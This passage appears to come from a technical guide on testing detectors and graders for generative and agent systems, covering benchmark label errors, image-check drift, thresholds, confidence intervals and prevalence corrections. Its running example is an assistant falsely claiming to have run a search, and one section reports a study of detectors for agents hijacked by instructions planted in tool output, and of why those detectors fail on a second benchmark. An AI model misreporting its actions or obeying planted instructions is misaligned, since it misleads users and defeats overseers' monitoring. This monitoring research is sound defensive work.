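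POPE takes its answers from COCO's labels, which contain errors. *Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate* (2024) corrected some of them, including a plate labelled as a bowl, and removed tables that might or might not be dining tables. Neuhaus and Hein then relabelled all 500 photos, with two people agreeing on each answer:

| POPE's answer | Correct | Wrong | Ambiguous |
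|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 76.9% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| "No" | 94.0% | 1.7% | 4.3% |

The wrong "yes" answers mostly involved similar objects, such as a scooter labelled as a motorcycle. The wrong "no" answers involved objects that are easy to miss, such as a person behind glass. Some cases were ambiguous, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

Correcting POPE's answer key almost doubled the number of wrong "yes" answers for most models on the random questions. InternVL2.5-26B's count rose from 60 to 111. About 140 of the key's 1,500 "yes" answers had been wrong, and the model had agreed with at least 50 of them, so it had received credit for repeating the annotators' mistakes. On average F1 across the three sets of questions, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth, while Ovis2-4B rose from third to first.

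### Why FID cannot flag a bad picture

For generated pictures, a common overall score is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). An image-recognition network called Inception turns each picture into a list of numbers. FID then compares the averages (μ) and the covariances (Σ) of those numbers for a set of real pictures and a set of generated ones:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. A lower FID means that the two sets are more alike.

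FID gives one number for a whole set of pictures, but a detector has to score each picture separately. A single picture has no covariance to compare. In a set of 10,000, replacing a normal hand with a six-fingered one moves the average by only a ten-thousandth of the difference between the two pictures. FID can also rise for harmless reasons, such as when a generator draws flawless hands in an unusual style.

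### Checking pictures with an object detector

One way to do that is to run an object detector, a model that finds objects in a picture and draws a box around each. GenEval, a benchmark from 2023, uses one to check pictures generated from 553 short prompts. As Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe in *GenEval 2*, the check has three parts:

1. A detector trained on COCO photos looks for the requested objects.
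2. To check a colour, a program masks the background around the object and CLIP, the model that compares images with phrases, identifies the colour.
3. To check a position, a program compares the coordinates of the boxes.

Each step has its own errors. The mask works badly on objects with holes, so the background can affect the measured colour. A correct picture of a suitcase under a table will probably fail, because their bounding boxes overlap too much. Even so, GenEval matched human judgement on 83% of pictures when it was released, and on 91% of those where the annotators were unanimous.

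### Checking pictures with questions

Newer checks use a vision-language model to answer questions about the picture. TIFA uses a language model to generate several questions from the prompt, and its score is the share that the vision-language model answers as expected. VQAScore uses a single question, whether the picture shows the whole prompt, and its score is the probability that the vision-language model assigns to "Yes".

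Kamath and colleagues combine the two in Soft-TIFA, which asks one question for each object, attribute or relation in the prompt and averages the probabilities of the right answers. Suppose the prompt is "three white bicycles" and the picture shows four. The checking model might give a probability of 0.95 to "bicycles", 0.95 to "white" and 0.2 to "three". The ordinary average of these is 0.70, while the geometric mean, the cube root of their product, is 0.57. A single low probability lowers the geometric mean more, which suits a rule that a picture is correct only if every part is.

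On the new GenEval 2 prompts, the geometric version of Soft-TIFA had an AUROC of 0.945 against human labels, compared with 0.924 for VQAScore and 0.916 for TIFA. Despite the high AUROC, the average score can't be read as a success rate. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the average Soft-TIFA score was 44.6%, while people judged 31.0% of the pictures entirely correct. Pictures with one wrong part still earn partial credit. To estimate how many pictures fail, a team would need to choose a threshold using human labels.

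Questions about how objects relate to each other seem to be the hardest. In *UniGenBench++* (2025), a Gemini model disagreed with the human consensus on 168 of 1,200 judgements. Compositional and relational questions accounted for 53.0% of these disagreements, and borderline visual evidence for another 21.4%. Individual people matched the consensus about 95% of the time. People agree less when they rate from one to five how well a picture fits its prompt. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024), which introduced VQAScore, reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for these ratings, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

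A single question about the whole prompt also doesn't identify what went wrong. To detect one behaviour, it makes more sense to ask about that behaviour. *FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach, using vision-language models to judge specific failure modes of image generators.

### When the check falls behind the generator

Kamath and colleagues tested whether GenEval still agreed with people. They collected 23,226 human judgements of pictures from eight generators, three for each picture. The table gives results for five of the generators, from oldest to newest, using the original prompts:

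| Generator | GenEval's score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5% | 56.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6% | 77.0% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% |

The gap grew from about two percentage points to 17.7, much larger than the gains of two or three points that papers often report on this benchmark. GenEval also scored Gemini below Qwen-Image, while people rated Gemini slightly higher. With longer, rewritten prompts, Gemini's human score reached 96.7%, which left little room to measure further improvement on the benchmark.

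Kamath and colleagues attribute the gap to a change in the images. Dining tables in COCO usually appear from above, with chairs or people around them. A newer generator may draw a correct table in a different setting, and the detector misses it.

However, the gap could grow even if the check's error rates stayed the same. Suppose it always catches 81% of bad pictures and wrongly fails 20% of good ones. More than half of Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures were bad, so the two kinds of error would nearly cancel, and the check would give a score of 44.9%. Only 6.9% of Gemini's pictures were bad, so the check would wrongly fail many more pictures than it wrongly passed, and the score would be 75.8%. Both figures are within half a point of GenEval's actual scores. The same error rates would give Qwen-Image 75%, but its actual score was 81.4%, so the check's accuracy probably does vary between generators.

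Their test of VQAScore with three checking models, released between August 2024 and September 2025, gives better evidence of drift. With each model, AUROC was high on pictures from generators older than the model and lower on pictures from newer ones. A change in the share of bad pictures can't explain the drop, because AUROC doesn't depend on that share. Soft-TIFA's AUROC fell less, perhaps because narrow questions are easier to answer about unfamiliar pictures.

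Whatever the cause, this disagreement makes GenEval a poor detector of failures in Gemini's pictures. GenEval failed 24.6% of them, while people failed 6.9%. Even if GenEval caught every bad picture, about 72% of its alerts were false. A check that worked well when failures were common can produce mostly false alerts as the generator improves, so a team should compare it with human labels again for each new generator.

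GenEval 2 has 800 harder prompts, each with three to ten parts to get right. People judged that the best of the eight generators got 85.3% of the individual parts right, but only 35.8% of whole prompts.

### Searching for combinations that fail

*FailureAtlas* generates the pictures it searches. Chen, Zhang and colleagues built it from a list of 758 objects and 437 attributes, such as colours, materials and lighting. They allowed at most two attributes per object and excluded implausible pairs, which gave about 7.36 million possible prompts.

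A vision-language model, Qwen2-VL-72B, checks the pictures by answering multiple-choice questions about them. The choices include up to five similar alternatives, plus "Others" and "Can not answer". A combination counts as a failure if fewer than 80% of the answers over its 25 pictures match the prompt.

The search begins with objects alone and adds one attribute at a time. If a combination fails, the search skips everything that adds to it, so if "screwdriver" fails, it doesn't try "red screwdriver". This saves a lot of work and helps find the simplest prompt that fails, although an extra attribute occasionally makes an object easier to draw. For example, "a red strawberry" can be easier than "a strawberry". A small model also predicts which combinations will fail so that the search can try them earlier, which roughly doubles the speed of finding failures.

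The table gives the number of failing combinations, with the share of tested combinations in brackets, for two older generators:

| Prompt | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Object alone | 162 (21.3%) | 91 (12.0%) |
| One attribute | 113,418 (84.1%) | 108,111 (72.0%) |
| Two attributes | 133,850 (44.0%) | 331,740 (37.3%) |
| Total | 247,430 (56.3%) | 439,942 (42.3%) |

SDXL Turbo is the stronger generator, even though it has more failures in total. It passed more of the simple prompts, so the search then tested more than twice as many combinations on it. The first row is a fairer comparison because it covers the same 758 objects for both generators.

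Some failures seem to come from a lack of training examples. In a sample of one million items from Stable Diffusion 1.5's training data, the objects and attributes that the model drew badly were rarer on average. Rarity doesn't explain every failure, since the model also drew some fairly common subjects badly, such as badminton.

### How the checker's mistakes become the generator's failures

These counts also include the checker's mistakes. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues compared its judgements with people's, the two matched on 96% of objects but only 84% of attributes (86% in their appendix).

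If a generator draws an attribute correctly in all 25 pictures but the checker misreads it 16% of the time, the combination would still fall below 80% about one time in five, assuming the result depends on that attribute alone. At a 4% error rate, this would almost never happen. Checker errors could therefore explain part of the sharp rise in failures once prompts include an attribute.

Consistent mistakes by the checker are worse than random ones. If it always mistook oval cakes for round ones, more pictures would not help. In the one-attribute tests of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an attribute appeared with about 300 objects on average, so one attribute that the checker always misread could create around 300 false failures. If that attribute were "oval", the generator would appear unable to draw anything oval. Before reporting such a pattern, a team should have people look at some of the failed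 pictures and test the checker on real photos that clearly show the attribute.

### Malformed hands and other artefacts

A picture can match its prompt perfectly and still show a six-fingered hand, which neither GenEval nor VQAScore is designed to catch. Researchers call such faults artefacts, which need their own labelling rules. *SalArt-VQA* (2026) classes extra fingers as a count anomaly and an extra arm as an anatomy anomaly. The artefacts it kept from the image generator Midjourney were most often in hands and limbs.

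*Towards Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences* (2026) uses a detailed prompt for its checking model. Six or more visible fingers on one hand count as a defect. Missing fingers do not count if an object, a fist or the angle of view could be hiding them. The prompt tells the checker to ignore people in the background and to answer "No" if it is unsure. These instructions should reduce false alarms, but a team using them to count every six-fingered hand would miss the ones in the background.

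A team that reuses existing labels may also have to change them. *ArtifactLens* (2026) narrows an earlier dataset of general artefacts to those affecting people, so a picture with illegible writing but a well-drawn person changes from a positive to a negative.

Some datasets also mark where the fault is. *Evaluating and Predicting Distorted Human Body Parts for Generated Images* (2025) introduces a dataset of about 5,000 pictures of people, with masks drawn over the distorted parts. It reports that nearly half of generated pictures of people had such distortions, and that existing metrics were inadequate for finding them.

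The usual way to compare a detector's region with a human-marked one is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area in both regions / area in either region

Suppose a person marks 4,000 pixels around a malformed hand, the detector marks 4,500, and 3,400 pixels are in both regions. Together the regions cover 4,000 + 4,500 − 3,400 = 5,100 pixels, so the IoU is 3,400/5,100, or 0.67. In object detection, a result usually counts as correct if its IoU is above 0.5, according to the paper on *VISLIX*, a tool for finding where object detectors fail (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025).

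That threshold can be misleading for small artefacts. If the person marks only the extra finger (600 pixels) and the detector marks the whole hand (6,000 pixels), the IoU is only 0.1 even though the detector has found the fault. The labelling rule should specify whether to mark the finger or the hand. A team that only needs to send bad pictures to a reviewer could accept a much lower overlap.

IoU is also of little use for normal pictures. If a picture has no artefact and the detector marks nothing, IoU is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. If the detector marks even one pixel, IoU is zero, the same as if it had marked the whole picture. The team therefore also needs the false-positive rate on pictures with normal hands, including hard negatives such as two clasped hands whose fingers are difficult to count.

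## Testing the finished detector

A detector usually does worse in use than it did while the team was building it, because the team kept the version that scored best on the examples it had. A fair test needs new examples, and the team has to make its decisions before anyone sees the results:

1. Freeze the labelling rule, the detector and the software that turns a score into an alert.
2. Set the threshold on validation data, which are labelled examples kept out of both the training and the final test.
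3. Run the detector on a representative sample of recent traffic and label what it flags. This measures precision.
4. Run it on a separate enriched sample with many positives and hard negatives. This measures recall.
5. Break the results down by subgroup.
6. Repeat the test on a source that supplied no training data.

The first step includes the alert software because even a good detector is useless if nobody sees its findings. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. In 125 of 220 conversations, the agent's built-in grader wrote a note about a suspected bug. None of these notes raised an alert, because alerts depended only on crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks. Testing the grader alone would not have revealed this problem.

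### Setting the threshold

A team can set a threshold by first choosing the recall it wants. To catch 90% of positives, it picks the score that 90% of its validation positives reach. Training positives are a poor substitute because the detector has already been fitted to them. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki set thresholds that caught 80% of the training positives, but one of their detectors caught only 68% of the test positives.

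The other way is to start from the number of alerts people can review. If reviewers can read 1,200 alerts per million turns, the team can score 100,000 recent turns and pick the threshold that flags 120 of them. Choosing the threshold this way needs no labels, but the team must then check recall at that threshold on the validation positives.

If the detector does badly in the final test, it would be a mistake to lower the threshold and report new figures from the same data, because the team would then have used the test data to choose the threshold. The team needs fresh examples for the next test.

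### How uncertain recall is

Suppose the detector catches 18 of 20 positives. The simplest 95% interval for its recall runs from 77% to 103%, which is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this problem and works better for small samples:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of positives caught, n is the number of positives and z is 1.96. If the detector catches 18 of 20 positives, the interval runs from about 70% to 97%.

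| Positives caught | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| 45 of 50 | 90% | 79% to 96% |
| 180 of 200 | 90% | 85% to 93% |

Small counts can support a strong conclusion if the result is bad enough. In one batch of 100 conversations, Zhang and colleagues found that the ordering agent's alerts caught none of the 23 defects that human review confirmed. Recall was therefore very low, with an interval from 0% to 14%. This recall covers only the defects that people found, and people miss some too. When two annotators separately checked another 80 conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in nine.

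The interval accounts only for sampling error among positives like those in the test. If every test positive came from the filter for search-related wording, the result is weak evidence of how well the detector catches false claims with other wording. In the earlier example, that filter found 75% of the false search claims. If the detector catches 90% of those and 40% of the rest, its true recall is 77.5%, but a test using only filtered positives would estimate about 90%, however many the team tested. The enriched sample should therefore include positives found in other ways, such as user reports, random audits and replays with the search tool switched off.

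### Measuring precision directly

Precision is easier to measure than recall because the team only has to label what the detector flags. In 100,000 random turns, the false-search detector would flag about 118, of which 18 would be real cases. Labelling those 118 turns would give a precision of 15%, with an interval of 10% to 23%. The team can't measure recall this way because the two missed cases would be among the nearly 100,000 unflagged turns.

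Before launch, the team may have no representative traffic on which to measure precision, and must then calculate it from recall, the false-positive rate and the expected prevalence. A small error in the false-positive rate can change the result substantially. If the detector wrongly flags 10 of 10,000 negatives, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%, which puts precision between 9% and 25% even if recall and prevalence are known exactly. An error in the expected prevalence matters as much. With a false-positive rate of exactly 0.1%, precision would be 8% if the behaviour were half as common as expected and 26% if it were twice as common.

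### Results by subgroup

A detector can be useful in one subgroup and nearly useless in another. Suppose browser arithmetic makes up 2.5% of ordinary traffic and contains 37.5% of the false search claims, as it did in the labelled sample. Prevalence is then 0.3% inside the subgroup and 0.013% outside it. If the detector's error rates are the same everywhere, its precision is 73% inside the subgroup and 10% outside it.

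But the error rates may well differ, since the subgroup also contains many hard negatives. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of the subgroup's negatives instead of 0.1%, its precision there would be only 21%. The team should report recall and the false-positive rate for each subgroup, along with the number of positives in it, because a detector that catches all five positives in a small subgroup could still have a true recall there as low as 57%.

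One threshold may also not suit every subgroup. Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026), in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, ran the same person detector on clean photographs and on copies with 17 kinds of added damage, such as blur and fog. The threshold with the best F1 was about 0.27 for clean images and about 0.05 for pixelated ones. Adjusting the threshold for each image raised average F1 from 0.641 to 0.660, a small gain for the extra work. Each subgroup's threshold would also need its own validation positives, which a team with 50 real cases can hardly spare.

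### A test with rare attacks

Abbasi and colleagues ran many of these checks on one set of detectors. The detectors search the record of an AI agent's tool calls for signs that the agent obeyed instructions an attacker had planted in a tool's output, such as an email telling the agent to send money.

An initial audit covered eleven earlier evaluations. In the test sets that mixed normal and abnormal cases, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the examples. None of the evaluations varied that share, and six did not test on data from a second source. The audit was not a systematic review, so it may have missed some work.

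They then trained several simple detectors on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic agent records. One combined ten features of the agent's behaviour, such as the number of tool calls, with counts of the tools it used. This detector had an AUROC of 0.879. At its training threshold it caught 77% of attacks and wrongly flagged 19% of the negatives. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one.

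Precision also depended on which negatives were in the test:

| Negatives in the test | Share wrongly flagged | Precision at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sessions only | 11.8% | 11.7% |
| The benchmark's mix, 27% hard negatives | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Hard negatives only | 38.7% | 3.9% |

Replacing the benchmark's mix of negatives with only hard ones lowers precision about as much as halving the attack rate would. The team should therefore report the false-positive rate separately for each kind of negative. For a detector of false search claims, the negatives would include true claims of a search, offers to search and references to an earlier search.

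### Tools that were not in training

The study also measured tool coverage, the share of tool calls in the test that use a tool seen in training. When the researchers hid the tool names at test time, the combined detector's false-positive rate rose from 19% at full coverage to 66% at zero. The rate for a detector that read the sequence of tool calls rose from 4.5% to 74%.

The best detector also depended on coverage. At full coverage, the sequence detector had an AUROC of 0.936, compared with 0.830 for a simpler detector that used only behavioural features, not tool names. At zero coverage, the sequence detector fell to 0.674, while the simpler one stayed at 0.830. The ranking began to reverse at around 50% coverage, so a company could be affected without replacing all its tools.

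The main cause was that the sequence detector had a special input for unknown tools that training never used, so its effect on the score was arbitrary. Replacing a random 20% of tool names with this input during training kept the false-positive rate between 5% and 7% at every level of coverage. AUROC still fell from 0.943 to 0.794, because the detector had lost useful information.

### A second benchmark

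The hardest test used AgentDojo, a separate benchmark with recorded runs of five commercial models. The table gives AUROC for each detector. The last column shows a control, the same kind of detector trained on part of AgentDojo.

| What the detector reads | Tested on AgentDrift | Tested on AgentDojo | Trained and tested on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural features | 0.830 | 0.482 | 0.741 |
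| Behavioural features and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Sequence of tool calls | 0.936 | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Embedding of each step | 0.998 | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| All the words | 0.999 | 0.520 | 0.996 |
| AlignmentCheck, not trained on either | 0.856 | 0.930 | – |

None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift ranked AgentDojo's records better than chance. The control was needed to check whether the attacks in AgentDojo were detectable at all. Most of the detectors did well in the control, although the behavioural features were fairly weak on AgentDojo as well.

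The detectors with near-perfect scores had probably learned to recognise traces of how each benchmark was made. In AgentDrift, the token "2026" appeared in 74% of ordinary training records but in under 5% of attacked ones. In AgentDojo, five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6% of successful attacks and in no ordinary run, so a search for those phrases had an AUROC of 0.998. A simple word-based classifier is a useful check in any detector test, because if it scores almost perfectly, the test set is probably too easy.

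AlignmentCheck is a released prompt that asks a language model whether each of the agent's actions serves the user's request. It did transfer, but with an open Llama model, its standard yes-or-no decision had a precision of only 9.6% on AgentDojo at a 2% attack rate. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, precision was 32% on AgentDojo and 5.4% on AgentDrift.

The researchers built most of the study's detectors themselves, so the results don't show that the published detectors in their audit would fail in the same way. They tested one pair of benchmarks in one direction, with only 392 ordinary AgentDojo runs. The two benchmarks differ in their tools, their attacks and their definition of a successful attack, and the study can't separate the effects of these differences. Many of the analyses repeated earlier ones whose results the researchers already knew. AlignmentCheck's results may also overstate how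 well it works, because its developer, Meta, had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo. None of this affects the precision calculation, which follows from the measured error rates.

A second source for the false-search detector could be another company's assistant or new replies to public conversations. If the detector fails there, the team should train a version on part of the new source. If that version works, the original had learned something specific to its training data.

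### Correcting the flagged rate

A tested detector can also estimate how common a behaviour is, but its raw count of flags includes false positives and leaves out missed cases:

flagged rate = recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

Solving this for prevalence gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after a 1978 paper. Dobi and colleagues recommended this correction for Pinterest's labeller. It subtracts the false-positive rate from the flagged rate, then divides the result by recall minus the false-positive rate. In the earlier example of false search claims, using a false-positive rate of 0.11% instead of 0.10% cuts the estimate from 20 per 100,000 turns to about 9.

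*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an interval for the corrected rate that allows for uncertainty in all three measurements. Suppose the team scores a million turns and measures the detector's errors on 50 positives and 100,000 negatives. If the estimate is 20 per 100,000, the paper's variance formula gives a margin of about 23, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 43. Most of that margin comes from uncertainty in the false-positive rate. Narrowing it to 10 would take about 1.2 million labelled negatives. Adding more negatives could not bring it below about 8, because the number of flags in a million turns also varies by chance.

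Labelling the flags takes far less work. A million turns produce about 1,180 flags, and reading them all would reveal about 180 real cases. Dividing 180 by a recall of 90% gives an estimate of 200 cases, or 20 per 100,000 turns, without using the false-positive rate. If recall could be anywhere from 79% to 96%, the estimate ranges from about 19 to 23 per 100,000, and chance variation in the count of 180 widens that range somewhat.

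The formula works better for common behaviours. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism. The grader had a recall of 87.1% and a false-positive rate of 3.2%. With those rates, the formula corrects a raw rate of 6% to 3.3% but leaves one of 20% almost unchanged.

Correcting a measured rate for the grader's errors also requires enough labelled examples both with and without the behaviour. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three examples for measuring one of its grader's error rates on a film dataset, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. The study kept the raw rates as its main result.

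Zhang and colleagues point out two more ways to misuse the formula. If a detector flags nothing, the corrected rate is zero or negative whatever the true rate is. The error rates must also apply to the same unit as the flagged rate. The ordering agent's alerts caught about a fifth of recurring kinds of defect, but that figure can't be used to correct a rate per conversation, because the alerts may have caught a different share of defective conversations.

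### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, correct the flagged rate without estimating recall or the false-positive rate. The detector labels a large random sample, and people label a small one that the detector has also scored. The small sample shows how far the detector's rate is from the true rate on average, and the method subtracts that difference:

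estimate = flagged rate in the large sample − (flagged rate in the small sample − true rate in the small sample)

For example, suppose a grader looks for partial refusals, which are much more common than false search claims. It flags 12% of 100,000 replies. People label 1,000 other replies and find 100 partial refusals. The grader flags 130 of these 1,000 replies, including 90 of the 100 partial refusals. It therefore overestimates the rate by three percentage points in this sample, so the corrected estimate for the 100,000 replies is 12% − 3% = 9%.

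The margin depends mainly on how often the grader and the people disagree:

margin = 1.96 × √(variance of (grader label − human label) / n + variance of grader label / N)

Here n is the number of human labels and N is the size of the large sample. The margin in the example is 1.4 points, compared with 1.9 for the human labels alone. Getting the same margin without the grader would take about 1,800 human labels.

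| Method | Estimate | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 10.0% | 1.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 8.8% | 1.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 9.0% | 1.4 |
| PPI++ | 9.3% | 1.2 |

The last row uses *PPI++* (2023), which adds a weight λ for how much to rely on the detector:

estimate = true rate in the small sample + λ × (flagged rate in the large sample − flagged rate in the small sample)

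With λ = 0 the estimate does not use the detector, and with λ = 1 it is the same as the original method. Here a weight of about 0.67 gives the smallest margin. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains the order of the three corrected methods in the table. It proves that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, and that for yes-or-no labels PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any method can be under the paper's assumptions.

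According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a poor detector makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, as long as its predictions are independent of the human-labelled data. That data therefore shouldn't include turns that the team used to train the detector or set the threshold.

For false search claims, the basic method would give a margin of error more than twice as wide as using the human labels alone, because the detector is wrong on about 0.102% of turns, mostly through false alerts, while only 0.02% of turns are positives. PPI++ would give the detector a weight of about 0.15, and the variance would be only 14% lower than without the detector. A random sample of 1,000 human-labelled turns would also usually contain no positives. Reading the flagged turns, with a smaller check of the unflagged ones, is still the better plan for a behaviour this rare.

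### Which correction to use for a grader

The two corrections rely on different assumptions. Prediction-powered inference assumes that the human-labelled sample resembles the traffic. An enriched sample breaks this assumption unless the team weights each label to account for its chance of selection. Rogan–Gladen allows prevalence to differ between the sample and the traffic, as long as recall and the false-positive rate are the same in both. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason, since teams often reuse one set of labelled examples for months.

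But the error rates may not stay the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models' answers to biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but a Mistral grader's raw marks put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Applying a Rogan–Gladen correction with one set of error rates for both models widened Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 points, with an interval that excluded zero.

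The grader was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Fiedler measures this with Youden's J, which is recall minus the false-positive rate, and was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The formula divides by J, so a small J magnifies every error in the other figures. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval that excluded the true difference.

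Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and weakening any claim that rests on a low J. When a behaviour is rare, the corrected rate can be inaccurate even if J is high. The false-search detector has a J of 0.90, but its corrected rate can be off by half because its false-positive rate is much larger than the behaviour's prevalence.

A corrected estimate isn't always more precise than one made from the same human labels alone. Lee and colleagues tested seven graders on human preferences between chatbot replies, and none was accurate enough for correction to improve precision. Even in the most favourable case, where half of the examples are positives, a grader with the same error rate on positives and negatives needs that rate to be below about 15% for correction to help.

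### When the grader changes

A grader that runs on another company's model can change without notice. If its scores fall, the team can't tell from the scores whether the assistant got worse or the grader became stricter.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses an anchor set to distinguish changes in the grader from other causes of changing scores. The anchors are a fixed set of human-labelled examples that the current grader rescores at regular intervals. Because the examples stay the same, any lasting change in their scores must come from the grader. In simulations with 200 anchors, the grader scored one anchor for every five new items. This setup detected a switch from one Gemini model to another in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on a second. With 50 anchors, scored a quarter as often, it detected the switch in only four of 60 runs on each dataset.

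A stricter grading prompt was harder to handle because it lowered the scores, which looked like a decline in the product. Li's method waits for the anchor scores to reflect any change in grading before attributing the drop to the product. With a wait of 300 items, it attributed the drop to the product alone in 10 of 120 runs on the first dataset and in none on the second.

Checking too often can also cause false alarms, because each check is another chance for one. It is common to test for a change at the 5% level each time a new score arrives. In Li's simulations on the first dataset, this raised an alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed. Li instead multiplies the evidence from successive anchors into a running product that starts at 1. If nothing has changed, the chance that this product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often it is checked.

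For false search claims, the anchors should be mostly positives and hard negatives, since random turns would only show that the grader still recognises easy negatives. Li also notes that the team has to refresh the anchors if its own standards change.

### When to test again

After any large change, the team should repeat at least part of the test:

| Change | What might go wrong | What to check |
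|---|---|---|
| New version of the assistant | It words true and false claims differently | New flags, and new positives from replays with the search tool off |
| New users or languages | Traffic moves into subgroups with no test results | Flagged and unflagged turns from those subgroups |
| New tool or log format | The detector can't match claims to searches | Turns that use the new tool |
| New version of the grader | It becomes stricter or more lenient | The anchor set |
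| New labelling rule | Old labels answer a different question | Borderline examples in every labelled set |

Between changes, the number of flags is the simplest thing to monitor. A million turns should produce about 1,180, and chance alone would rarely move this by more than 70. If it rises to 1,360, false search claims may have doubled, or the false-positive rate may have risen from 0.100% to 0.118%. Labelling 200 of the flags would usually show which, because about 53 would be true positives in the first case and about 26 in the second.

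A fall in recall is harder to notice. If recall halved, the number of confirmed cases would fall from 180 to 90, just as it would if the behaviour became half as common. The team can tell these apart only with new positives that the detector did not find, so it should keep collecting a few from user reports and replays and labelling a small sample of unflagged turns. The sampling method from Marsigli and Lopez de Haro suits these regular checks because it assumes labels arrive in batches and the budget is small.

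The team should also monitor subgroups separately. In Li's simulations, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline confined to one topic, while one that tracked each topic did.

When the number of alerts jumps, raising the threshold can return it to normal, but this can't help much if the detector no longer ranks positives above negatives. Abbasi and colleagues reset thresholds in this way on types of task that were absent from training. At a 2% attack rate, the recall of their sequence detector fell to between 12% and 27%.

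The team should collect new labels instead if reviewers confirm a smaller share of alerts, users report false claims that the detector missed, or a growing share of tool calls involves tools absent from training. If reviewers start to disagree about alerts more often than the original annotators did, the behaviour may have taken a form that the labelling rule does not cover, and the team should revise the rule before labelling anything else.
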